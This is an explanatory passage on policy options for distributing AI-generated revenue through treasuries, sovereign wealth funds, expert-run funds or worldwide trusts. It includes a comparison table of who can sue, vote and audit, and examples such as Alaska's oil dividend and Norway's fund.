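AI revenue could go to a national treasury, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or a private distributor like those in *The Windfall Clause*. The last two rows of the table show two versions of that proposal.

| Who holds the money | Who can sue over its use | Who can vote | Who can audit | What people abroad get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Usually few people | Citizens, for the lawmakers who set the budget | National auditor | Mostly foreign aid |
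| Sovereign wealth fund | Depends on the law that created it | Citizens, indirectly | National auditor, in Norway's case | Usually nothing directly |
| Expert-run charity fund | Attorney general, or an outsider named in its charter | Only its managers | The same outsider, if the charter allows it | Grants where they do the most good |
| Worldwide trust | Any beneficiary, so in principle anyone | Perhaps beneficiaries, on some major decisions | Trustees answer to beneficiaries under trust law | An equal share |

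Citizens have the most say over the revenue when it goes to a treasury, but voting gives them only imprecise control over any one part of a budget. US courts rarely let people sue over federal spending just because they pay taxes. People in other countries cannot vote for the lawmakers who decide how to spend the revenue, even if they bought the AI services that produced it.

A sovereign wealth fund can save the money for later generations and keep a sudden boom from swelling the budget, but a government that lives on the fund's income still lives on rents. Belfer Center (2026) counts such income as one of five kinds of rent in the Middle East, alongside oil, foreign aid, land sales and trade routes such as the Suez Canal. Norway's fund spreads its risk by investing in thousands of foreign companies, whereas the value of a fund that held only AI shares, as Sanders proposes, would depend on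 a single industry.

Paying citizens directly from a public fund gives them a reason to watch it, though not necessarily a right to its money. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half. A state senator and two former lawmakers sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needed the legislature's approval each year, like other spending.

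Private distributors do better for people outside the home country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the expert-run fund recruit managers from several countries and forbid them to approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. They would also consider setting up several global trusts, each based in a different country, so that firms could stop paying one if a government seized it or its trustees became corrupt.

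The right to sue a worldwide trust might mean little in practice. The example payment of $488 billion would give each of today's 8.2 billion people about $60, far too little for someone in Kenya to hire a lawyer abroad. Beneficiaries would need to sue as a group or have a well-funded organization act for them.

Their third design is a fund that uses AI for development projects. Its board could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The companies would bring technical knowledge, but they would gain influence over money meant to compensate for their power. To limit that influence, they could advise the board without voting.

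A government could combine these arrangements by spending part of a levy through its own budget and sending a fixed share to a worldwide trust. Its citizens would keep control of most of the money, and people abroad would have a claim on the rest. But unless a treaty protected that claim, the legislature could cancel future payments whenever it needed the money at home.
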